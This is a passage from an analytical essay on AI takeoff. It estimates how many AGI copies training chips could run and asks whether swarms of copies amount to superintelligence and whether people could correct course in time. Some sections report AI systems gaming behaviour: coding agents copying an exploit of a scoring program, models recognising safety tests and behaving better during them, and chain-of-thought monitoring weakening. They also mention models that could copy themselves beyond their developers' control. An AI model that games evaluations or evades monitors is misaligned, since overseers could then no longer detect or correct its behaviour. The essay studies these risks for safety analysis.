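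The rule of thumb for training and inference costs shows what drives the result. With W weights and D training tokens, C is about 6WD and f is about 2W, so

N = 3D / (T × r).

The number of weights cancels out of the formula because a model ten times as large takes ten times as much computation to run, but training it on the same data in the same time also takes ten times as many chips. For a run of 100 days on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 52,000 copies at 100 tokens a second. The illustration gives 12 million because its figures imply more than 3,000 trillion training tokens, most of which would have to come from AI-written data and the model's own attempts at problems. If the developer used 20 tokens per weight, a well-known rule for getting the most out of pretraining, the same 10^29 operations would train a larger model, and the chips could run about 2 million copies of it.

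The more computation it takes to train AGI, the more copies its developer can probably run when training ends. Suppose AGI needs ten times as much computation as expected. A company that trains on ten times as many chips for 100 days can afterwards run ten times as many copies if the model is no larger, or about three times as many if weights and training tokens grow in proportion. A company that keeps its old chips and trains for 1,000 days gets no extra copies. But that run would be several times longer than the longest one worth doing, so companies have good reason to add chips instead.

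### Published estimates

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, made an early estimate of this number. It assumed that a human-level AI would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. At those rates, the computation used for training would provide 10^16 seconds of running time, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. If the training had taken 100 days, the same chips could run more than a billion copies at once. The assumed figures came from a report that used the human brain as a guide to how much computation AI would need, and they are now mainly of historical interest.

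In his 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson gave an example in which the training chips could perform 40 million forward passes a second. A forward pass is one trip through the network and produces one token. At 10 tokens a second, a rate he has used elsewhere for a person's thinking, speaking and writing, the chips could match 4 million workers. He accepted that the first AGI might need a thousand passes to match one second of an expert's work. The chips would then match 40,000 people, still far more than the hundreds who were then improving the leading models. He expected later systems to need only a few passes for each second of an expert's work.

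*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post written for a course on AI safety, compared several methods and estimated a range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of human equivalents. The lowest and highest estimates rest on doubtful assumptions about how much computation it takes to run an AGI. The lowest, about 8,000 to 90,000, keep the ratio between training computation and computation per token where it was for GPT-3. By the formula above, the AGI would then train on only 300 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the 15 trillion in the earlier example, and have more than 100 quadrillion weights. The highest estimate for 2030, about 6 billion, assumes that a token from an AGI takes no more computation than one from GPT-4. Methods based on the human brain and on the expected number of chips give roughly 20 million to 200 million for that year.

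Epoch AI's 2025 *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5, which was already in use, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which suggests 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which suggests 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to reach an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks GPT-5 could do, so they could not have replaced 7 million employees.

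GPT-5 used between about 30 and 280 tokens for every second of human work, so the 100 assumed in the figure of 12 million is realistic for tasks like these. The lower figure of 120,000 assumes 10,000 tokens per second of human work. An AGI might need that many for problems far beyond GPT-5, but GPT-5 used far fewer on ordinary software tasks.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives a more detailed projection for the AI 2027 scenario. In early 2027, the leading company uses only 6% of its computing power to run 300,000 copies for research, each at about 20 times human speed. By the end of the year, it runs 600,000 copies, which are faster and much more capable.

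The next table converts the estimates into workers who think at human speed.

| Source | What it counts | Human-speed workers |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, 2022 | Copies that the training computation could run for a year | Several hundred million |
| Davidson, 2023 | Copies on the training chips, in a worked example | 4 million, or 40,000 if each second of work takes a thousand passes |
| *Counting AGIs*, 2024 | The first AGIs, mostly on chips from one training run | Tens of thousands to hundreds of millions |
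| Epoch AI, 2025 | GPT-5 on the chips that OpenAI used to run its models | 7 million, for tasks it could do |
| Dean, 2025 | Research copies in early 2027, on 6% of one company's computing power | 6 million |

Three of these sources give figures between 4 million and 7 million copies, but their agreement is partly a coincidence, since they consider different models and different numbers of chips. The pessimistic estimates are more significant, because even they are in the thousands or tens of thousands. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have a combined staff of around 10,000, not all of them researchers.

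### Hardware overhang

The idea that AI might arrive when there was already plenty of hardware to run it is older than language models. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the common argument that affordable computers would soon match the human brain and that human-level AI would follow within about two decades. They considered what would happen if software, rather than hardware, were the last obstacle.

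Sandberg explained the two cases in a talk summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the last obstacle, researchers will build a human-level AI as soon as they can afford a computer powerful enough to run it. They will have little computing power left for copies, and the number of copies will grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software is the last obstacle, computers will keep improving while researchers search for the missing ideas. By the time someone finds them, existing computers will be far more powerful than one human-level AI needs. This surplus, called a hardware overhang, would let people immediately run many copies, or much faster ones.

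If chips become 1.35 times more cost-effective each year, as Epoch AI estimates, each copy would be 20 times cheaper to run after a ten-year search for the right software. Higher spending on chips would add to the surplus of computing power. Sandberg concluded that AI would probably arrive gradually if it came early and abruptly if it came late, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth arrival. Salamon (2011) similarly argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware by the time AI arrives to run it much faster than a human thinks.

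Sandberg suspected that software was the limit, because a billionfold increase in computing power since 1970 had not improved AI nearly as much. The later success of very large training runs suggests that hardware mattered more than he thought. By his argument, that should make a gradual transition more likely. But his argument concerns the hardware needed to run an AI, and neural networks need far more hardware to train than to run. A company with barely enough chips to train an AGI within a few months would have far more than it needed to run one. So there could be an overhang even if hardware was the last obstacle.

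There would be few copies at first only if the AGI was also very expensive to run. This could happen if developers reached human level early by letting a weaker model reason for a very long time. *Counting AGIs* quotes a report in which Davidson allows for this possibility and expects the first AGI workforce to be smaller than the human one. The number of copies could then grow quickly as developers reduced the cost of running each one, but this growth would give people some warning.

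An overhang can exist even when no chips are idle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a tight market in which the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. But the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest did other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The owners could switch many of those chips to running AGIs if that became more profitable.

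### Memory and long reasoning

The formula counts only arithmetic, but chips also have to move data. To write each token, they must fetch the model's weights from memory, along with a stored record of all the text the copy is working with. Copies on the same chips can share the weights, but each needs its own record, which grows as the text gets longer.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much input length matters for Nvidia's newest chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Running an open model with a trillion weights, these chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the minimum speed in the analysis, they could run about 570 million copies with the shorter input and 14 million with the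 longer. Part of the drop comes from the extra work of reading the input. For an AGI that kept track of a long project, the number of copies would probably be closer to the lower figure, unless developers found a more compact way to store what it had read.

Memory also limits how well a company can trade copies for speed. Dean gives the example of 1,000 powerful chips of a kind that might exist in 2027. They could run 440,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion weights at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Making each copy 30 times faster reduces the number of copies 440-fold, so total output falls by more than 90%, a serious loss if research needs fast copies more than many copies.

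Long reasoning also takes up chips. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* explains that if a model needs a lot of computation on each task to perform well, its developer can run fewer copies at once, and the first human-level systems will cost more. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) predicts that this will reduce the impact of the first human-level models, but only if developers use the extra computation when they deploy a model. If they also trained models on the answers from long reasoning, later copies could reach similar answers with less reasoning. The shortage of copies would then be worst when AGI first arrived and would ease with further training.

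### Competition for the same chips

A company can't run copies on all its chips without stopping its other work. In Dean's projection for early 2027, the leading company uses 30% of its computing power for training, 27% for producing synthetic training data, 20% for serving customers and 14% for experiments. The copies that do research get 6%. Their share stays at 6% all year, while the share for experiments rises to 35%, because extra researchers would be of little use without the computing power to test their ideas.

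The research copies therefore start with a fifth as much computing power as training. In the illustration, a fifth of the training chips could run about 2.3 million copies, or do the work of about 23,000 people if the model needed 100 times more tokens. The lower figure is only about twice the combined staff of the leading AI companies, although the copies could also work around the clock. Dean calls these shares a best guess, but any company that wanted to keep improving its models would face a similar choice. If a company used its whole training cluster to run copies, it would have to find other chips for the next training run or delay it.

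A developer might not have to choose so strictly, because the cluster that trains a model is only part of what a large one has. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, at the end of 2025. Over that year it divided its computing power about evenly between research and customers. OpenAI could therefore run many more copies by turning customers away, but customers help pay for the chips, most of which it rents.

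A company could also rent more chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from its rival xAI, with chips equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* argues that a company whose AGIs could do any remote job would earn enough to outbid every ordinary customer for cloud computing, and could keep expanding until AGIs were running on most of the world's chips. If 7 million digital workers need the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, as in Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, then the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100s probably in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 could support about 230 million digital workers.

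The post assumes that rival companies would compete for the chips, or that a government would keep its AGI on secure computers. The commenter replies that competition between two companies with AGI would only decide whose AGIs ran on the chips. This reply is convincing over a year or two, but less so over the first few weeks, because existing contracts would tie up many chips and the new copies would enter a market already short of chips. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them has been growing 3.4-fold.

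Even with these limits, a company could add AI researchers far more quickly than human ones. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the difference with computer chips. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s, and each of them needed years of training. A company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. It could also make each copy cheaper to run. If better algorithms alone cut running costs threefold a year, the same chips could run about a third more copies by the end of a 100-day training run.

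The estimate of a few hours holds only if the researchers start with a small share of the company's chips. If they already used 6%, as in Dean's projection, the company could increase their number at most 17-fold, which would leave no chips for experiments, customers or the next model. Tripling their number would take only another 12% of its chips.

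## Whether many copies add up to a superintelligence

If thousands or millions of copies of the first AGI already counted as a superintelligence, the takeoff would be over before the next training run began, and slow training would leave no time to correct course. Whether they would count depends on how demanding the definition of superintelligence is and how well copies of the same mind work together.

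### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

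A developer could speed up an AGI or run more copies of it without changing its weights, by using faster chips or more of them. Improving the quality of its thinking probably requires better weights, and therefore more training. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo compares a person whose brain is twice the normal size with two ordinary people working together. He expects the larger brain to be much more intelligent, because its parts develop together and fit together more efficiently. Adding copies of an AGI is more like adding people than enlarging a brain. However, Bostrom argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually invent the technology for the other two. A collective of AGIs could therefore design a quality superintelligence, but would still have to train it.

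The standard for superintelligence also varies. A large group of AGIs might easily meet Bostrom's, which is a comparison with humans in general. In his 2020 report, Ngo required a superintelligence to do better than all of humanity could if everyone coordinated globally without help from other advanced AI. Genewein and colleagues set a standard between these two, a ten-year effort by experts. They chose a high standard partly to avoid separating individuals from groups. They also considered calling a system superintelligent only if adding a large group of people to it made practically no difference, but decided that this might be too strict.

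### The case for copies

Human history is the main reason to take collective superintelligence seriously. Ngo points out that no single human was clever enough to take the world from the chimpanzees, and that millions of people did it by building up knowledge over many generations. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) objects that groups also show collective stupidity, so AI agents that talk to one another need not become wiser. That is true, but copies of an AGI would have some advantages that groups of people lack.

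The simplest advantage of many copies is that they can divide a problem without first finding and training specialists. One copy can keep only a limited amount of text in view, but a group can give each member a different part of a large project. Communication would also be easier. The head of a large company can't talk to every employee, so information passes through layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to everyone. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in coordination when AI takes over research from people, partly because new copies can start with the same background knowledge as the old ones.

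Copies could also learn from one another. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that if developers fine-tune one copy (train it a little further), they can apply the change to all the others. A commenter replies that fine-tuning a model for one task slightly harms its performance on others. A company therefore probably couldn't merge a million separately trained copies into one model with all their skills. Written notes and software tools avoid this problem because any copy can use them without changing its weights.

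Training a group to cooperate is harder. If many agents succeed or fail together, developers may not know which ones were responsible. Ngo describes an agent that starts to learn a useful skill but at first gets in the others' way. This lowers the group's score, so the agent learns to stop trying.

Shared goals might matter as much as shared knowledge. In a 2010 paper about software emulations of human brains, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Their owner could regularly delete copies and replace them with a saved version that had proved loyal and productive. A company could treat copies of an AGI the same way. This would prevent many of the conflicts that weaken human organisations, but if the saved version had a dangerous goal, so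 would every copy.

Genewein and colleagues expect such collectives to form either by design, for example as fully automated companies, or by growing out of markets in which AGIs buy and sell services and prices coordinate the work. Either kind could become a "group agent", whose beliefs and goals differ from those of its members. A superintelligence that grew out of a market would have no launch date, so people might not know when the takeoff period had ended.

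The same report calls it an open question how much a group of identical models gains from working together. Human groups outperform individuals partly because they can do many things at once and partly because their members have different skills. Copies can clearly do many things at once too, and today's AI groups get most of their benefit this way, since their specialists are often the same model with different instructions.

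### The parallelisation penalty

Doing many things at once helps only if the work can be split. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are complete. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps of one hour each, and its longest chain has 50. One agent needs 1,000 hours, while a million agents need at least 50, so they can be at most 20 times faster.

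Agents also duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes" and often write it as

output = N^λ,

where N is the number of workers and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, output grows as the square root of headcount. Then 10,000 copies do the work of 100, and a million do the work of 1,000.

Toby Ord tried to measure λ for AI agents in his 2026 essay *Swarm Scaling*. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that a swarm of four agents used about twice as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time, which matches the square-root rule. Overall, ten times as many agents did three to five times as much work, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If that held for larger groups, 10,000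 copies would do the work of 81 to 625. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

People pay the same penalty, which changes the comparison with human groups. If each copy works s times as fast as a person, N copies working for a time T achieve

s × N^λ × T.

The table shows how many copies would match each threshold under the square-root rule, if every copy were as capable as the people it is compared with. Bostrom gave no number, so the first row assumes a hundred times the output of one expert.

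| Threshold | Human effort to match | Copies at human speed | Copies at ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 100 times one expert | 10,000 | 100 |
| Genewein and colleagues | 30,000 experts for ten years, matched in one | 3 million | 30,000 |
| Ngo | 8 billion people | 8 billion | 80 million |

In the earlier illustration, the chips from one training run could do the work of 12 million people, or of 120,000 if the AGI had to reason at great length. At human speed, 12 million copies would meet the first two thresholds but not Ngo's, while 120,000 would meet only the first.

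In these figures, making copies faster raises output more than increasing their number by the same factor, because only adding copies brings diminishing returns. In Dean's example of 1,000 future chips, making each copy 30 times faster cuts the number of copies by a factor of 440. Under the square-root rule, output would still rise by a factor of 30 ÷ √440 ≈ 1.4, although the chips would produce far fewer tokens in total. If λ were 0.7 instead of 0.5, output would fall by more than half. A company would therefore need to know λ to decide whether to run its AGIs as fewer, faster copies.

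λ might also change. Trammell uses the term "parallelisation technology" for whatever lets more researchers work at once, such as better tools for managing teams of agents. If it improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, it won't hold back an intelligence explosion. If it improves more slowly, the explosion could take longer or not happen at all. Hardly anyone has measured it.

The formula counts only the amount of work, so it treats a hundred ordinary ideas as equal to one that no ordinary researcher would have had. Nobody has tested it with millions of agents.

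### Shared errors

If 10,000 people estimate something independently, many of their errors cancel out. Copies of one model differ somewhat, because they see different text and their answers involve some randomness, but they have the same blind spots. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average of N estimates is only as accurate as the average of

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 copies are worth about ten independent estimators, and no number of further copies would improve on that.

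Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Copies of a single model would probably agree even more often.

Research suffers if everyone pursues the same idea. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) draws on the philosophy of science and research on organisations to argue that deep breakthroughs are more likely to come from groups of AI agents that think differently from one another.

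Agents can quickly lose what variety they have. In *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, Bakker (2026) gave 32 coding agents a hard optimisation problem. When every agent could see all the others' programs and scores, more than half were soon working on versions of one program that was only slightly ahead. Once one agent found a way to exploit the scoring program, nearly all the others copied the exploit, and more than 90% of the resulting gains disappeared in a separate test.

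In other runs, each agent could see only three or six others. These groups kept pursuing several approaches, and after the fully connected groups had stalled, they improved 5 to 16 times as much on the separate test. The exploit spread in only one of these 13 runs, compared with all four runs with full visibility. The runs are few, but they suggest that unlimited communication, one of the supposed advantages of copies, can make a group perform worse.

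Having copies communicate less preserves the differences between them but doesn't create many new ones. Trammell expects that fine-tuning and continual learning could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are easier to change than brains. If so, copies might need some further training to become a good research community, though probably much less than a new model would need.

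### Kasparov against the World

Variety isn't always enough. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Several strong young players recommended moves, and a large online forum analysed them. Kasparov won in 62 moves over four months.

The World played far better than most of its members could have alone, and Kasparov had to work unusually hard. He later admitted that he had read the team's public discussions. Most of the voters were amateurs, and voting is a crude way to combine analysis, so 50,000 copies of a strong player with a better procedure might have beaten him. But a chess player gains an advantage by seeing further ahead than the opponent, and adding more people who see less far is an inefficient way to do that. A single chess program on an ordinary laptop would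 now beat either side.

This counts against the idea that copies can replace quality. It is also bad news for people, because humanity would be in the World's position if a quality superintelligence ever existed.

### Experiments with teams of agents

How much better a team of AI agents does than a single agent in experiments depends heavily on whether the team gets more computing power. Anthropic's research tool, which uses several copies of Claude, did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 on an internal test, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. But it used 3.75 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI attributes many of the gains from such teams to the extra tokens.

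*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by giving single agents and teams the same instructions, tools and computing budget. It compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, testing 260 combinations of model, team and task. Some teams had a coordinator, some let their members talk to one another, and some did both. In the fourth kind, the agents worked separately until a final step combined their results.

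| Task | Change in success rate compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Everyday office work | −11% to +6% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Computer administration | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis suited teams because different agents could study regulation, company filings and news at the same time, but planning in Minecraft required steps in a fixed order. A single agent made one item in three moves: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft it. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, then spent much of its budget on messages between agents. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where that agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

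These experiments show that splitting a fixed budget among several agents often worsens performance. A company with AGI wouldn't have to split a fixed budget, because it could give each copy its own chips. The models used in the experiments are also more than a year old.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured how much faster teams of AI agents finish work than a single agent. They gave teams of one to five agents 20 programming tasks and varied how many of the tasks depended on earlier ones. Amdahl's law, which also limits how much research can speed up, implies that five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can happen in parallel, 1.7 times as fast if half of it can, and 1.2 times as fast if only 20% can. As the law predicts, teams gained more speed when more of the work could happen in parallel.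 On the most divisible tasks, their typical speed-up was about 2.2, below the theoretical limit, though teams of Claude models came close to that limit.

Adding agents can also become wasteful while a team is still small. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members, and that larger teams used more on coordination. A larger team might still finish sooner, so a company in a hurry might prefer one.

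How much agents gain from working together also depends on what they are trying to produce. In *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026), AI agents lived in a simulated society and invented technology. Some became explorers, builders or maintainers without being assigned those roles. Interaction helped most when the agents had to build and maintain a collection of technologies, and less when the aim was to find one record-breaking object. This resembles Chai's distinction between the share of steps a swarm completes and the best single result it finds. Superintelligence in every field would need broad progress, but a breakthrough in AI design might be a single result.

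In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents could produce such breakthroughs. He concludes that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems often shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. He also notes that at OpenAI, token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only 60%. Experiments also need chips, which more tokens can't supply, so this comparison is weaker evidence against large numbers of agents than it looks.

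Naam's conclusion is compatible with Ord's. Ord estimates how long one agent would have to work to match a swarm, and by his figures a large swarm might do in days what would take one agent years. Naam asks whether the swarm can solve problems that one agent couldn't. A swarm could speed up the search for an idea that a single AGI would eventually find, but replacing centuries of that AGI's work wouldn't help if it would never find the idea. The dispute is therefore partly about how far one AGI could get with unlimited time, which short experiments with small teams can't reveal.

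### The Navier–Stokes proof

The largest public test so far came in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether a smooth flow can break down is a $1 million Millennium Prize problem. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that under a smooth outside force, the equations can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds.

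The agents largely organised themselves. ClawBeat's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) reports that they exchanged 2.7 million messages, while people set the overall goals and changed the direction of the work once. On average, each agent sent a message about every 20 minutes. The management scholar Ethan Mollick had expected people to have to design AI teams carefully, much as they build a company, but the case helped persuade him that organising work is one more thing AI can learn (Mollick, 2026, *The Dot and the Swarm*).

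The agents worked for a combined 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. Ord estimates that one agent would have needed between ten months and six years to achieve the same result, if it could have found the proof at all. No human institution could assign 10,000 mathematicians to a problem and have them finish within four days. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a company can assemble a large and useful group of AIs far faster than it can train a new model.

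The swarm's share of the discovery is less clear. In September, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had entered into Codex, its coding tool, during the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. According to a VentureBeat headline, however, OpenAI couldn't rule out having benefited from a researcher's private Codex data.

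The dispute matters for judging what swarms can do. Even if the method came from people, the agents showed that they could carry out a difficult plan extremely quickly. If they found it themselves, they also supplied the kind of insight that sceptics expect to be the bottleneck. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a proof of blow-up with no outside force, which the mathematician Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. They had a great deal of help from AI and also produced a version that a computer can check. So progress on the problem did not require a vast swarm that organised itself.

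OpenAI's result also lacks a comparison showing how much the number of agents contributed. This would require giving the same model the same problem with one agent, then with 100 and 1,000. The model itself may have mattered more than the number of agents.

Mathematics suits copies unusually well because they can explore many approaches at once, and a proof checker rejects a false proof even if all 10,000 agents believe it. Few other subjects have such a strong defence against shared errors. At the coding company Cursor, a swarm built a web browser from scratch, but Lin admits in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software". A good browser must meet many requirements that no single test captures, as must a good business plan or military strategy.

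A swarm solved one famous problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve, but each of the three thresholds requires superiority in virtually every field. Copies of an AGI would begin with broader abilities than today's agents, so they might reach the thresholds without new weights. They would be most likely to surpass human organisations first in subjects where computers can check the results, such as mathematics, programming and much of AI research.

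People would also find it hard to supervise a swarm in those subjects. The Navier–Stokes agents sent more than eight messages a second. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, doubts that people can keep track of more than about ten agents and wants governments to outlaw large swarms. Other AIs could help monitor the swarm, but copies of the same model might overlook the same mistakes.

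## Whether people would use the time

To correct course, people have to notice that something is wrong, agree on a response, carry it out and wait for it to take effect. These steps mostly happen in sequence, so their durations add up, and a correction can come too late even if no single step is especially slow. Slow training can give people more time, but it doesn't make them notice a problem or agree on a response sooner.

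### Noticing

Developers monitor AI agents largely by having a second model read what an agent does and the reasoning it writes down as it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, warned in May 2026 that such oversight might erode. It interviewed 25 experts about how this could happen for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* By December it had test results, and its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

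AISI took six or seven months to get from a warning to measurements, which is quick for a public body. But if METR's 3.6-month doubling time is right, the tasks that AI could complete became more than three times as long in the meantime.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent. Models with a lower pretraining loss can solve more without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor. People could spend a long training run studying the current model and still know too little about the next one.

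Models also often suspect that they are in a test, and a model that suspects this may behave better than it otherwise would. A simple model of safety testing in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, helps to show what this costs. In it, the chance that a system fails a test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose developers think a new AGI is equally likely to carry a risk of 1% or 50%. If it passes five tests in a row, the probability that they have the dangerous version falls to

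0.5⁵ ÷ (0.5⁵ + 0.99⁵) = 3%.

If the dangerous version recognises every test and behaves well, passing five tests leaves the probability at about 50%, and more months of the same tests would not help. Developers would need tests that the model can't tell from ordinary work, or a way to work out its intentions from its internal workings.

Accidents may give clearer warnings than tests do. Taylor and colleagues point to recent incidents, including one during AISI's testing, in which AI systems did not behave as intended. But nobody can count on a harmless accident happening early in the takeoff.

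### Agreeing and acting in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary framework for government agencies to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Within two weeks, the government had taken two models off the market by other means.

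On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, even to the company's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. The programmer Simon Willison was sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening, and his log shows a reply at 9:58 p.m. Eastern time and an error message at 9:59 (Willison, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after it ended.

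A government can therefore act on a deployed model within a day. It could move this quickly partly because few people had to agree. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it apparently followed a report from Amazon that someone had got around the models' safeguards, rather than a formal test or an agreed threshold. The legal basis was also weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes export-control law as a strained fit and notes that the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. If a court agreed in a later case, the government might lose this power when it needed it most.

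The letter also covered who could have the models, but did not order the company to stop training their successors. That would be a serious gap during a takeoff, when the most important copies would probably be doing research inside the company.

More orderly arrangements have taken longer. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of vetted organisations. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October that the public still didn't know which models it covered. Legislation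 can take even longer. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, which is longer than many of the forecast takeoffs would last.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The article draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. Some employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models. Some also fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety.

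In response, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. The delay is a small example of a company using the start of a training run as a point to pause and address risks.

Mills's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how widespread these fears are. If the account is right, people have been much quicker to notice the problem than to agree on a response. One option under debate is to keep the strongest models for internal use, which could make it harder to correct course next time. This would protect customers, but the models could still help build their successors, and fewer outsiders would see what they could do. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make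 it safe."

### Waiting for a correction to take effect

Anthropic could withdraw its models within minutes because it controlled access to them. Nobody could do the same once thousands of people had downloaded a model's weights, or once a model had copied itself to other computers.

Some corrections also need a new training run. If a dangerous tendency comes from pretraining, developers may have to train a replacement, and slow training delays the replacement as much as it delays a more powerful successor. Suppose superintelligence is one training run away and runs take six months instead of three. People have three more months, but retraining also takes three months longer, so they gain nothing if the remedy requires it. They gain the full three months only if the right response, such as cutting off access or stopping the next run, needs no new model.

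Slow training therefore helps people who are prepared to stop more than people who hope to repair the system and carry on.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

The economist Li Gan has modelled what happens when a developer stops and later resumes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures AI capability on a scale from 0, for a system that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This is roughly the takeoff period. Capability F grows according to

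dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where K is the developer's computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive that research is. Productivity rises tenfold between the two ends of the scale, because better AI does better research. Computing power doubles every six months, and because of the square root, four times as much of it makes progress twice as fast. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half only about 3.

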